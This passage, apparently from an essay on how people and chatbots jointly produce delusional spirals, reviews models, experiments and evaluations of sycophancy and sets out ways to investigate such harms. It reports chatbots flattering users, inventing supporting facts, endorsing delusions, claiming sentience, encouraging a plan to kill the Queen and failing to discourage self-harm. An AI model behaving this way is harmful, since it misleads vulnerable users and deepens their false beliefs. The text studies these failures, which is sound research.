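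Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) suggest in *Characterizing the spiral* that a chatbot's mirrored language, personalised content and sycophancy combine in an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have been through one. These traits are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others. If the surveyor calls his pattern "prime resonance" and the chatbot adopts the term, it is mirroring his language, even if it then says that the resonance is an illusion. If it explains that years of measuring land have taught him to see what mathematicians miss, it is creating new, personalised content from his history. If it merely says that he is right, it is being sycophantic.

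A chatbot can go beyond agreeing with a user by supplying personalised content. In a press report that Augustin and colleagues cite, a man asked ChatGPT to search a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. Instead of just agreeing that there might be some, ChatGPT reportedly found references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Milder personalised content seems to be common in long spirals, since the chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages.

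The evidence for these ideas is uneven. Augustin and colleagues cite several studies showing that models mirror their users, including an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o. The model adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users drifted more slowly towards its way of writing. But nobody has tested whether closer mirroring makes a delusion more likely. Augustin and colleagues also describe the idea that the three traits work together as a hypothesis. The idea that attachment to a chatbot makes people easier to mislead has little direct support too. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study of general-knowledge questions in which people's beliefs shifted more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent. Thinking it was conscious was a poorer predictor. Researchers have studied the effect of sycophancy on belief much more thoroughly, both in theory and in experiments.

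### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

Dohnány and colleagues' account relies on human biases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Kartik Chandra and three colleagues, shows that a chatbot can also lead an unbiased user into false beliefs, at least in a mathematical model. The user in the model updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

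Suppose the surveyor is unsure whether his pattern is a real law of numbers or a coincidence. In fact it is a coincidence. He starts each round of conversation by stating one of these two views, chosen at random in proportion to his confidence. If he is 60 per cent sure that the pattern is real, he says it is real six times in ten. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, such as the results of two checks on the pattern. Each result supports the pattern with probability 3/5 if the pattern is real and 2/5 if it is a coincidence.

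The chatbot reports one result. With probability π, it validates him by reporting whatever best supports the view he has just stated, and it will invent a result if it has to. Otherwise it picks one of the two checks at random and reports it truthfully. So π measures how sycophantic the chatbot is. The surveyor doesn't know about the flattery. He treats every reply as an honest report of a randomly chosen check, and revises his odds accordingly:

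new odds = old odds × (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = old odds × 1.5.

A reply that goes against the pattern divides the odds by 1.5. Here is how a conversation might begin if the chatbot validates him every time (π = 1).

| Round | View he states | What the reply supports | Odds that the pattern is real | His confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | real | real | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
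| 2 | real | real | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | coincidence | coincidence | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 4 | real | real | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 5 | real | real | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |

In round 3 he happened to voice a doubt, and the chatbot supported that too, since it isn't trying to convince him of anything. But as his confidence grows, he voices fewer doubts, so the chatbot supports fewer. If he voices no more, the fourteenth reply puts him twelve confirmations ahead. His odds are then 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which means he is 99.2 per cent confident. Eleven confirmations would leave him just short of 99 per cent. The early replies matter most. With these numbers, a user who is three confirmations ahead has about a 97 per cent chance of ending up certain of the falsehood rather than the truth.

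Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user ever became at least 99 per cent sure of the false hypothesis. This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot (π = 0). The evidence then favours the truth by three to two, and an undecided user would need twelve more pieces of evidence for the falsehood than for the truth to become that sure. The chance of this ever happening is (2/3)¹², which is less than one in a hundred. The rate of false certainty rose with π. It was already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1. At π = 1 the replies contain no information about the world, so an undecided user is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth, and users who end up right have no better grounds for their certainty than those who end up wrong.

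### Why compare flattery with random error?

A chatbot that invents facts can mislead people even if it never flatters them. To separate the two effects, Chandra and colleagues programmed another chatbot that, with probability π, gives a random reply regardless of what the user has said.

At π = 1, the random and flattering chatbots are equally dangerous in the first round, because an undecided user has an even chance of hearing support for the falsehood from either. After that, the random chatbot's replies are still coin tosses, but the flattering chatbot's replies lean towards the falsehood whenever the user does. Over 100 rounds, the false side gets twelve ahead at some point in about 23% of runs with the random chatbot and in 50% with the flattering one. The user reasons the same way in both cases, and neither chatbot's replies depend on the facts. Only the flattering chatbot's replies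 depend on the user's messages, so the extra cases are due to feedback. In the simulations, the flattering chatbot produced more false certainty than the random one at every value of π above zero.

This comparison also shows that some users become certain of a falsehood without feedback, through a run of random errors in the chatbot's replies. Nothing these users wrote contributed to those replies, so this would be the chatbot's error rather than a joint failure.

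### Truthful chatbots and warned users

Chandra and colleagues tried a chatbot that could not invent facts and could flatter only by choosing which true result to report. This remedy reduced the rate of false certainty, but sycophancy still had a significant effect at π = 0.1.

Each check favours the false pattern with probability 2/5, so at least one of two checks favours it with probability 1 − (3/5)², or 64 per cent. A chatbot that flatters the surveyor truthfully can therefore support his mistake in about 64 per cent of the rounds in which he voices it, although most of the evidence is against him. When he voices the truth, it can support that 84 per cent of the time. If it flatters him in every round, further conversation tends to bring him back to the truth when his confidence in the mistake is below about 71 per cent, but tends to strengthen the mistake when his confidence is higher,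 even though the chatbot never tells him anything false.

Another remedy is to warn people. In this version, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and exactly how its flattery would work, but not how often it flattered (π). He estimated π from its replies while making up his mind about the pattern. False certainty became much rarer. It was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but became less common from 0.6 upwards, because sycophancy is easier to detect in a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything. A sycophantic chatbot is more dangerous when it is informative often enough to be worth listening to.

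Even when the remedies were combined, a warned user was at greater risk with a truthful but flattering chatbot than with an impartial one whenever π was 0.2 or more. The truthful flattering chatbot also misled warned users more often than the flattering one that invented facts, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

### How far does the model reach?

Chandra and colleagues conclude that we should not regard delusional spirals as a sign of lazy or irrational thinking. That is right if it means that a spiral alone does not prove the user reasoned badly. But their unwarned user mistakenly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. He reasons perfectly from that assumption, and whether he should have made it depends on what he could be expected to know.

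Chandra and colleagues report that a user who starts out more confident in the truth, rather than at even odds, is less likely to spiral, though the pattern of results stays the same. If the surveyor had started by giving his theory one chance in a thousand, he would have needed to get 29 confirmations ahead instead of twelve. He would also have voiced the theory in only one round in a thousand, and in the other rounds a flattering chatbot would have supported his disbelief. So the model explains how a half-convinced person becomes certain, but not how he came to be half convinced that he had overturned number theory. Sleep loss, drugs or an emerging illness might account for that earlier step, but the model includes none of them.

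The model also leaves out loneliness, other people and everything else the user might read. A real surveyor could ask a colleague. The model's user has only one belief, which is either true or false, whereas real delusions grow by acquiring new parts, such as the bribed mathematician. Later models add some of what is missing. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) gives the user biases and a liking for flattery, and finds two stable states of opinion, one of them delusional. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. These models show that, under their assumptions, a spiral can happen to a rational user, but only observation can show how often it happens to real users.

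### Experiments on people

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested both links with real participants, though not with chatbots. They showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. When human answers are inconsistent, a program can predict them better by leaning towards the more common answer, which exaggerates the bias.

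A new group of participants then judged faces and saw the program's answer after giving their own. Before this they had answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time, which showed no overall bias. During the exchange they did so 56 per cent of the time on average, and 61 per cent in the last block of trials. They weren't simply copying the program, because they judged each face before seeing its answer. When people took the program's place at both stages, the bias did not grow. Part of the difference was due to believing the answers came from a program, because participants learned less bias from the same program when they thought it was a person. In a related task with moving dots, participants underestimated how much a biased program had influenced them.

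The experiments, which involved 1,401 people, show that a machine can amplify a small human bias and pass it on. But one group supplied the bias and another learned it, and the program did not adapt to the person using it. The surveyor's chatbot, by contrast, responds to him within seconds.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) comes closer to testing Chandra and colleagues' model. In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey. The rule was that all three are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another example from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The five groups of participants differed in how the chatbot chose its examples or spoke to them.

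When the chatbot drew examples at random from a list of even numbers, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. With an ordinary GPT-5.1, which had no instructions about choosing examples, only 5.9 per cent did. Participants in the random group soon saw examples that did not fit their guesses, and their confidence fell by 57 points on average. With the ordinary chatbot, confidence rose by 5 points. Results were similar when the chatbot was instructed to confirm the participant's guess, with 8.4 per cent finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points.

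In the random group, the examples did not depend on the participant's guess, so the person had no influence on what the chatbot said, as in Chandra and colleagues' comparison. The examples here were also true, which makes this group more like people talking to an impartial chatbot than to one that errs at random. The participants who received confirming examples were dealing with something like the truthful flatterer, since numbers such as 8, 10, 12 do obey the rule. The main weakness of the experiment is that nobody cared much about the answer, since the task took about five minutes and a person can give up a theory about even numbers without embarrassment.

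*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical version of a chatbot. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. On a seven-point scale, participants who talked to it rated themselves 1.04 points more in the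 right than those who talked to the critical version, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The differences were larger in the imagined quarrels, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 for making amends.

Some of the other results bear on Dohnány and colleagues' account. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right participants felt they were, which is weak evidence against the idea that chatbots persuade by seeming human. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI system, but it swayed them just as much. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13 per cent more inclined to come back for advice, which could prolong a loop as well as strengthen it.

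*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports similar effects on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Cheng and colleagues compared agreeing replies only with disagreeing ones, because participants often took neutral replies for approval. Their results therefore don't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

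*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared decisions made with and without a chatbot. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or did not, and then decided. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings, and brought those with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to move people further apart.

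The likely explanation is that the chatbot also mentioned things participants had not thought of. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, the moderating effect disappeared, though participants still became no more extreme than people who had no chatbot. They also enjoyed the more sycophantic version less, which is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' finding unless people like some flattery but not a lot.

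The experiments consistently show that sycophancy pushes people towards what they already think. Their results conflict on whether an ordinary chatbot, with all its useful information, leaves people worse off than no chatbot. The comparison with no chatbot is the relevant one for a joint failure, because by definition the harm would not have happened without the AI system's contribution. Conlon and Schwardmann's average is good evidence that most short consultations do no such harm. It is much weaker evidence about the surveyor, who spent a month on one belief and wanted it to be true.

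Conversation with a chatbot can also weaken a false belief. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI system argued against conspiracy theories that participants held. In one, participants' belief initially averaged about 81 on a 100-point scale. Compared with a control group, a dialogue lowered belief by about 12.5 points, and a single tailored message lowered it by about 10. Most of the benefit therefore came from the facts rather than the back-and-forth. These participants were not psychiatric patients, and delusions are by definition hard to argue with. But if the chatbot had answered the surveyor's first message with a counterexample, the false belief might not have developed further.

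### The loop in real conversations

All of these experiments lasted minutes, and none of the participants became deluded. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the loop in the logs of the same nineteen users that Moore and colleagues had described. A program labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then tried to predict these labels from earlier messages, using one statistical model in which the chatbot echoed the user without influencing them and another in which each influenced the other.

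The two-way model fitted far better, with a test statistic of 2,988 against a significance threshold of about 8. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and it was the larger effect after about two turns.

The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence on it overall. Averaged over the conversations, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional. This fits how chatbots work, since they continue a text that includes their own earlier replies, such as the surveyor's letter to the government agency. The study found that a person also tends to stand by what he has said, but the chatbot's consistency lasted slightly longer. *AI Psychosis* (2026) likewise finds that delusion-related language can build up over long conversations. The increase was greater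 for themes that explain events, such as threats or the user's special importance, than for descriptions of experience.

Mehta and colleagues point out that one message can predict the next without causing it. A worsening mania could change both parties' messages together, and so could a change of subject, as with the romantic messages in the same logs. The program that labelled each message also saw the three messages before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. The chatbot would then appear to influence the user even if it didn't. Labelling each message on its own would help to show how large this effect is. Randomly assigning people to chatbots that encourage or challenge their delusions would settle whether the chatbot has an influence, but Mehta and colleagues rightly say that this would be unethical.

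## How can an investigator tell that a failure was joint?

A failure is joint if it needed both parties and developed through their exchange. An investigator therefore has to ask what would have happened if the chatbot, the person or the exchange had been different.

An investigator can test whether the chatbot's contribution was necessary by asking what the same person would have done with a different chatbot. If a blunter chatbot would have answered the surveyor's first message with a large prime that did not fit his pattern, and he would then have gone to bed, the original chatbot's flattery was necessary to the harm. If he would have resigned whichever chatbot he used, either his condition would have ruined him anyway or all the chatbots would have flattered him. To tell which, the investigator must also consider how the same month would have gone without a chatbot.

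The choice of substitute can also mislead in the other direction. The patient who misremembered his dose would have taken the overdose even if he had not used a chatbot, but an accurate chatbot would have corrected him. An investigator can test whether the chatbot was a necessary cause by comparing it with no chatbot, and whether its developer could have prevented the harm by comparing it with a better one.

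An investigator can keep the model and replace the person to see whether something about that person was necessary for the harm. The rested number theorist gets the same flattering reply and is unharmed, so the surveyor's condition mattered. If nearly everyone who sent that first message ended up resigning, the product itself would be dangerous, and the surveyor's lack of sleep would explain little.

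A case can pass both tests without containing a feedback loop. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a model that invented no court opinions would have prevented the harm, and so would lawyers who looked the opinions up. To test for a loop, the investigator has to keep the same person and model but remove the feedback. The surveyor's chatbot would still discuss prime numbers, but a coin toss before each message would decide whether its reply supported or questioned his idea. If he then loses interest, the harm depended on the chatbot's adapting to him. If he still resigns, there was no loop, and his exhaustion merely coincided with the chatbot's flattery.

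The investigator has to weight the coin correctly. Perhaps 38 of the chatbot's 40 replies supported the surveyor, but many did so because of what he had already written. A coin weighted to give support 95 per cent of the time would therefore include the loop's effect in the comparison, and might convince the surveyor even faster than the chatbot did. A fairer weighting is the share of supportive replies that the chatbot gives to people who raise the idea without committing themselves to it. Chandra and colleagues' model included a comparison of this kind, with a chatbot that erred at random.

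This is how the tests would come out in four cases, on the facts assumed so far:

| Case | Harm avoided with no chatbot? | With a different person? | With the feedback cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surveyor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyers who file invented court opinions | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chatbot that gives everyone the same dangerous dose | Yes | No | No |
| A man already developing schizophrenia who comes to think a chatbot has supernatural powers | No | Yes | No |

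The surveyor and the lawyers differ only in the last column. With real people, nobody can simply fill in the answers, and some of these tests are much easier to run than others.

### Replaying a conversation with another model

Anyone with access to a model can run it on a stored conversation as often as they like. Shah and Morrin's patient did this informally when he gave his prompt to another chatbot. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did it systematically in *DelusionEval*, using the logs of 18 people who had been through delusional spirals, drawn from the collection of 19 described earlier.

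They split the logs into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages and searched for those in which the chatbot often showed one of 16 behaviours. These included endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, declaring love and discouraging self-harm. Eight researchers read the candidate windows, removed identifying details and kept up to 50 for each behaviour. This produced 589 different conversation histories.

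For each user message in a history, the model being tested received the original transcript up to that point and wrote a reply. GPT-5.1 then scored the reply for the behaviour in question. In an earlier check, GPT-5.1 had agreed with the majority of human judges on about 80 per cent of messages. The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and xAI, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. The table covers four of the behaviours and gives the percentage of replies that showed each.

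| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims sentience | Ascribes grand significance | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85.4 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 45.4 | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 22.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 33.3 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 49.1 | 37.4 |
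| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 5.7 |

The models differ greatly, and a model that does well on one behaviour can do badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B seldom endorsed a delusion but hardly ever discouraged self-harm. Newer and larger models were not reliably better. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment to the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Longer histories also made replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before the window, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent.

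Across the four behaviours that the researchers grouped as delusional, the original chatbots scored 86.2 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 15.6, an apparent improvement of 70.6 points. But GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored only 50.3 when rerun, as the second row of the table shows. About half of the improvement therefore appears when the model barely changes, which is a reason for caution in reading the other rows.

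The way the researchers chose the windows probably explains much of this. They picked ones in which the chatbot had behaved especially badly, and a second attempt by the same model will usually be milder, just as pupils picked for their worst exam result tend to do better next time. Moore and colleagues also point out that the original chatbots may have had hidden instructions, memories of other conversations or a slightly different version of the model. For 26 per cent of the original replies, the model is unknown. It is fairer to compare models that were all run again, and GPT-5.4 still beats GPT-4o by 34.7 points in that comparison.

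So a different model would often have given these users a different reply. But the test can't show whether they would have escaped their delusions, because it discards each new reply and returns to the original transcript. If a new model answered the surveyor's first message with a counterexample, the next message would still be his original one, asking whom to warn. From then on, the transcript would also present the old model's flattery as the new model's own words. *DelusionEval* is therefore closer to a test of whether a model can rescue a conversation that has already gone wrong. Mehta and colleagues regard this as a separate skill that evaluations should also test.

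### Simulated people

An investigator cannot return the surveyor to his state of mind on the first sleepless night and see how he would respond to a different chatbot. Researchers who need a user that reacts to new replies usually have a language model simulate one.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) varied both the person and the model by pairing simulated users with different chatbots. They created 30 users by combining five vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and depression, with six aims, such as getting a belief validated or getting help with something risky. Each user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots. Another model rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

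The chatbots behaved worst with the characters who had psychosis or mania, and significantly better with simulated healthy adults who had the same six aims. The results also depended on the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 on average, GPT-5 scored 3.02 and Grok 4 scored worst. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users and Anthropic's models had done the rating, the researchers repeated Claude Sonnet 4.5's test with GPT-5 playing the users and rating the responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's original score.

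These results make it plausible that the same chatbot is riskier for some people than for others. But the score measures the chatbot's conduct, and a simulated user cannot suffer real harm, such as losing a job. The simulated user also had instructions to try to draw out unsafe replies, which real patients do only sometimes.

Twenty-seven clinicians rated the exchanges and judged only 1 per cent of them clearly artificial. This suggests that the simulated users sound realistic, but a counterfactual test depends on how they react. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's opinion, and compared the user's next message with one written by a simulator. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna,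 an OpenAI model, pushed back 27.1 per cent of the time in both situations.

The simulator mostly objected when the chatbot was wrong, even if the chatbot was agreeing with the user. When the chatbot endorsed an opinion that a judging program labelled false, the simulator disputed it 58.1 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent for real users. A simulated surveyor with this habit would correct the chatbot's number theory, so the spiral would never start. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reacted to disagreement more like people, though they objected far too often overall. The exact figures are uncertain because Huang used programs to label the messages, and with one alternative judge the difference between Luna and real users almost disappeared.

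Studies of other tasks also find large differences between simulated and real users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap for 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. In customer service, simulated users are often too patient. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that AI agents succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with real people, but in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated ones. The simulated customers in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) used polite expressions in 39.2 per cent of their messages, about twice as often as real customers.

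An investigator who swaps the chatbot may also change the simulated person without meaning to. The language model playing the person fills in whatever its instructions leave out, using the conversation so far. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language, the man may become a serious athlete, and if the coach speaks in general terms, he may become someone less active. Because of this effect, which they call user drift, a difference in outcome may come from the change in the person rather than the change of chatbot.

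Lin and colleagues suggest checking for drift by asking the simulated users about something that the chatbot could not have changed. An investigator might ask each simulated surveyor whether bipolar disorder runs in his family. If P₁(z) and P₀(z) are the shares giving answer z after talking to each of the two chatbots, the drift is

½ Σ |P₁(z) − P₀(z)|,

added up over the possible answers. Suppose 30 per cent say yes after talking to the flattering chatbot and 10 per cent after talking to the blunt one. The drift is then ½(0.2 + 0.2), or 0.2, whereas with a large sample of real people assigned at random it would be close to zero. Specifying more of the relevant background in advance reduces the problem but does not remove it.

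### Cutting the feedback in practice

Real people can take part in this test if the belief is harmless. Batista and Griffiths came close to running it with their number game, in which one group received examples from a fixed list whatever they guessed. But the list was also a fair sample of the numbers that obeyed the rule, so this group had better evidence as well as no feedback on their guesses. A cleaner comparison would have given them examples that confirmed other people's guesses. Also, 16.1 per cent of this group dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those who received confirming examples.

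Feedback does not always amplify a user's belief. In another group in the experiment, the chatbot chose examples to contradict each person's guess, and confidence fell by 20.6 points. Its replies depended on the user as much as a flattering chatbot's do. An investigator who finds that a chatbot adapted to its user therefore still has to show whether it reinforced the user's belief or challenged it.

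Researchers studying actual delusions have removed the feedback only in statistical models. Mehta and colleagues compared a model that included the chatbot's influence on the person with one that left it out. Economists call this kind of evidence Granger causality, which means only that one series of events can be predicted better from its own past and another series together than from its own past alone.

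A company could run an experiment without encouraging anybody's delusions. It could give a random half of its users a version that stops growing more agreeable as a conversation goes on, and then compare how often conversations spiral in each group.

### Stopping the chatbot and starting it again

Doctors can test whether a drug caused a reaction by stopping it (dechallenge) and giving it again (rechallenge). If a rash fades when a patient stops the drug, returns when she takes it again and fades once more when she stops, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. The method works best when the reaction comes and goes quickly and nothing else in the patient's treatment changes. Doctors seldom restart a drug on purpose after a dangerous reaction, so many rechallenges happen by accident and under poor conditions.

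Accidental tests of a chatbot have the same weakness. Augustin and colleagues report that Ms A relapsed when she went back to the chatbot after stopping antipsychotics. Stopping an antipsychotic can cause a relapse by itself, so her history would look the same whether the chatbot, the missing drug or both caused the relapse.

To separate the drug's effect from the chatbot's, she would have had to resume the chatbot while her dose stayed the same, or stop the drug while staying away from the chatbot. Doctors could hardly arrange this for an investigation, but both sequences almost certainly occur naturally among many patients. The investigator would still need to know whether the symptoms or the chatting came back first, since someone who is becoming manic again may open the chatbot because she can't sleep.

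Beliefs also differ from rashes in that they can outlast their cause. If the surveyor's wife took his phone away for a week, he would still have the drafted letter, his notes and his conviction, so his failure to improve would not rule out the chatbot as a cause. Rechallenge may not repeat the original conditions either, because the company may have replaced the model. At best, the method shows that a person becomes ill while using the chatbot and recovers after stopping, which would be equally true if the chatbot's replies had never adapted to anything he wrote.

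### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object

The four roles Torous described come from a classification he published with Matthew Flathers, a computer scientist, and Spencer Roux, who has schizophrenia. They argue in their abstract, on the website of the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, that the roles call for different clinical and technical responses.

The catalyst is the hardest role to establish. An investigator needs good evidence that the person was well before the heavy chatbot use began, and some reason to think he would have stayed well without it. A clean medical history is not enough, because everybody who develops schizophrenia has a clean history until the first episode. Family history, drug use, sleep and age all matter, and Torous warned in the Harvard Gazette interview that press reports may leave such details out.

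To call the chatbot an amplifier, the investigator needs a record of how severe the symptoms were before and after the person started using it. Torous imagined a patient who is managing an illness well until a romance with a chatbot keeps her up all night and away from other people. The transcript might contain nothing delusional, since the damage could come entirely from lost sleep. In that case, sleep data from her watch might be better evidence than the chat log.

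The boundary between these two roles depends on when an illness counts as having begun. Bergson and colleagues classed the chatbot as a catalyst in only three of their 28 cases, although 17 of the patients were in their first psychotic episode. At least seven of those 17 must have been in the amplifier class, because only ten cases fell outside it. The researchers presumably judged that these patients already had symptoms when the chatbot became involved.

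The investigator can use the transcript to establish co-authorship by listing the parts of the story and finding who introduced each one. In the surveyor's log, he noticed the pattern and the chatbot linked it to encryption. He then decided that somebody needed warning, and the chatbot wrote the letter. The investigator also needs evidence that the story led to risky action. Torous gives the example of a man who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his plan. Court records preserved the conversation.

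A clinician can usually tell whether a chatbot is the object of a delusion by asking the patient what he believes. But the answer doesn't show what caused the belief, as Torous's patient with emerging schizophrenia illustrates.

A chatbot can have more than one of these roles, because the catalyst role concerns when the illness began, the co-author role how the story developed, and the object role what the delusion is about. The surveyor's chatbot was both a catalyst and a co-author, and would also have been the object if he had decided that it was a spirit. An investigator should therefore record the evidence for each role separately. Co-authorship comes closest to a joint failure, but a transcript showing that both the person and the chatbot contributed to the story does not prove that it would have ended without the exchange.

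### The records an investigator needs

An investigator needs the full log to use any of these methods. Selected screenshots from Shah and Morrin's patient could have made ChatGPT look consistently reckless or consistently sensible. The user usually has the conversation unless he has deleted it, and his family may be able to find it. Moore and colleagues got their logs from users, relatives and the Human Line Project, and had to leave out some that were hard to read, such as image files.

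A complete log may still not identify the model. Mehta and colleagues could not determine which model eight of their nineteen users had mainly talked to. The user may know the product's name, but only the company can establish which version answered on a given night. The company also controls the hidden instructions. Nobody can replay the conversation faithfully without knowing the version and the instructions, and changes in them may account for part of the difference between GPT-4o's original replies and its later ones.

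Stored memories and the user's settings are easier to obtain if he still has the account, though he may have changed them since. Some users also create a memory manually. One person in Moore and colleagues' study asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations and kept revising it. An investigator who saw only one of those conversations might think the chatbot had started talking about its own consciousness almost unprompted.

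Information about when symptoms appeared is scattered among doctors, relatives, employers and sleep trackers, and donated chat logs seldom include it. Moore and colleagues made every question in their survey optional, and the logs they received through the Human Line Project didn't include even the users' ages. Investigators who start from medical notes may know when the patient stopped sleeping but not what the chatbot wrote that night.

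An investigator is most likely to miss the user's other contacts, because nobody holds a record of them all. The surveyor may have posted his pattern on a forum, consulted a second chatbot or argued with his wife. If his brother-in-law was urging him every evening to patent the idea, the chatbot's replies may have mattered much less than they appear to in the log. The brother-in-law would be in that log only if the surveyor mentioned him.

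## What does accident investigation add?

The surveyor's chat log could help show that he and the chatbot caused the harm together, but not why a company was offering people such a flattering chatbot or why nobody there noticed its effect on some of them. Investigators of plane crashes and factory explosions routinely ask questions like these.

Investigators used to look mainly for a broken part or a careless operator, and tended to stop when they found one. Either finding gave a simple explanation, and the obvious remedy was to replace the part or the person. But a new operator in the same job often makes the same mistake, and some accidents happen while every part works as its designers intended.

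### Accidents as failures of control

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are very hard to avoid in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts of the system affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in. A nuclear power station has both properties. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, summarises the theory as treating accidents as unwanted but inevitable. The surveyor's conversation was loosely coupled, since he had a month to put down his phone, so Perrow's theory does little to explain why he didn't. It applies better to an AI agent that can delete a database in seconds.

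Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, was more interested in how organisations come close to disaster. In a 1997 paper, he described managers trying to cut costs and workers trying to save effort. Each shortcut seems safe because nothing went wrong after the last one. Work therefore drifts towards the limit of safety, and people may not know where the limit is until they cross it. If this is right, the last person to make a mistake before an accident matters less than they appear to, because somebody else would probably have crossed the limit soon afterwards.

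Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is less fatalistic than Perrow. She treats safety as a problem of control. Her accident model, STAMP, starts from the control structure, which consists of the people, organisations and devices that constrain a process and the instructions and feedback that pass between them. Thermostats, managers and regulators are all controllers in this sense. Each needs a goal, some way to act, feedback about the process, and a reasonably accurate picture of the process's current state. If a controller lacks any of these, an accident can happen even if nothing breaks.

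Leveson's method for investigating accidents is CAST (causal analysis based on systems theory). Investigators begin by establishing what the loss was, which hazard led to it and what happened in what order. They then draw the control structure that should have prevented the loss. For each controller, they ask what it did or failed to do, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. Next they look for problems that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication, commercial pressure or gradual changes in the organisation. Finally, they recommend improvements and a way to check that these work.

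### The Tempe crash

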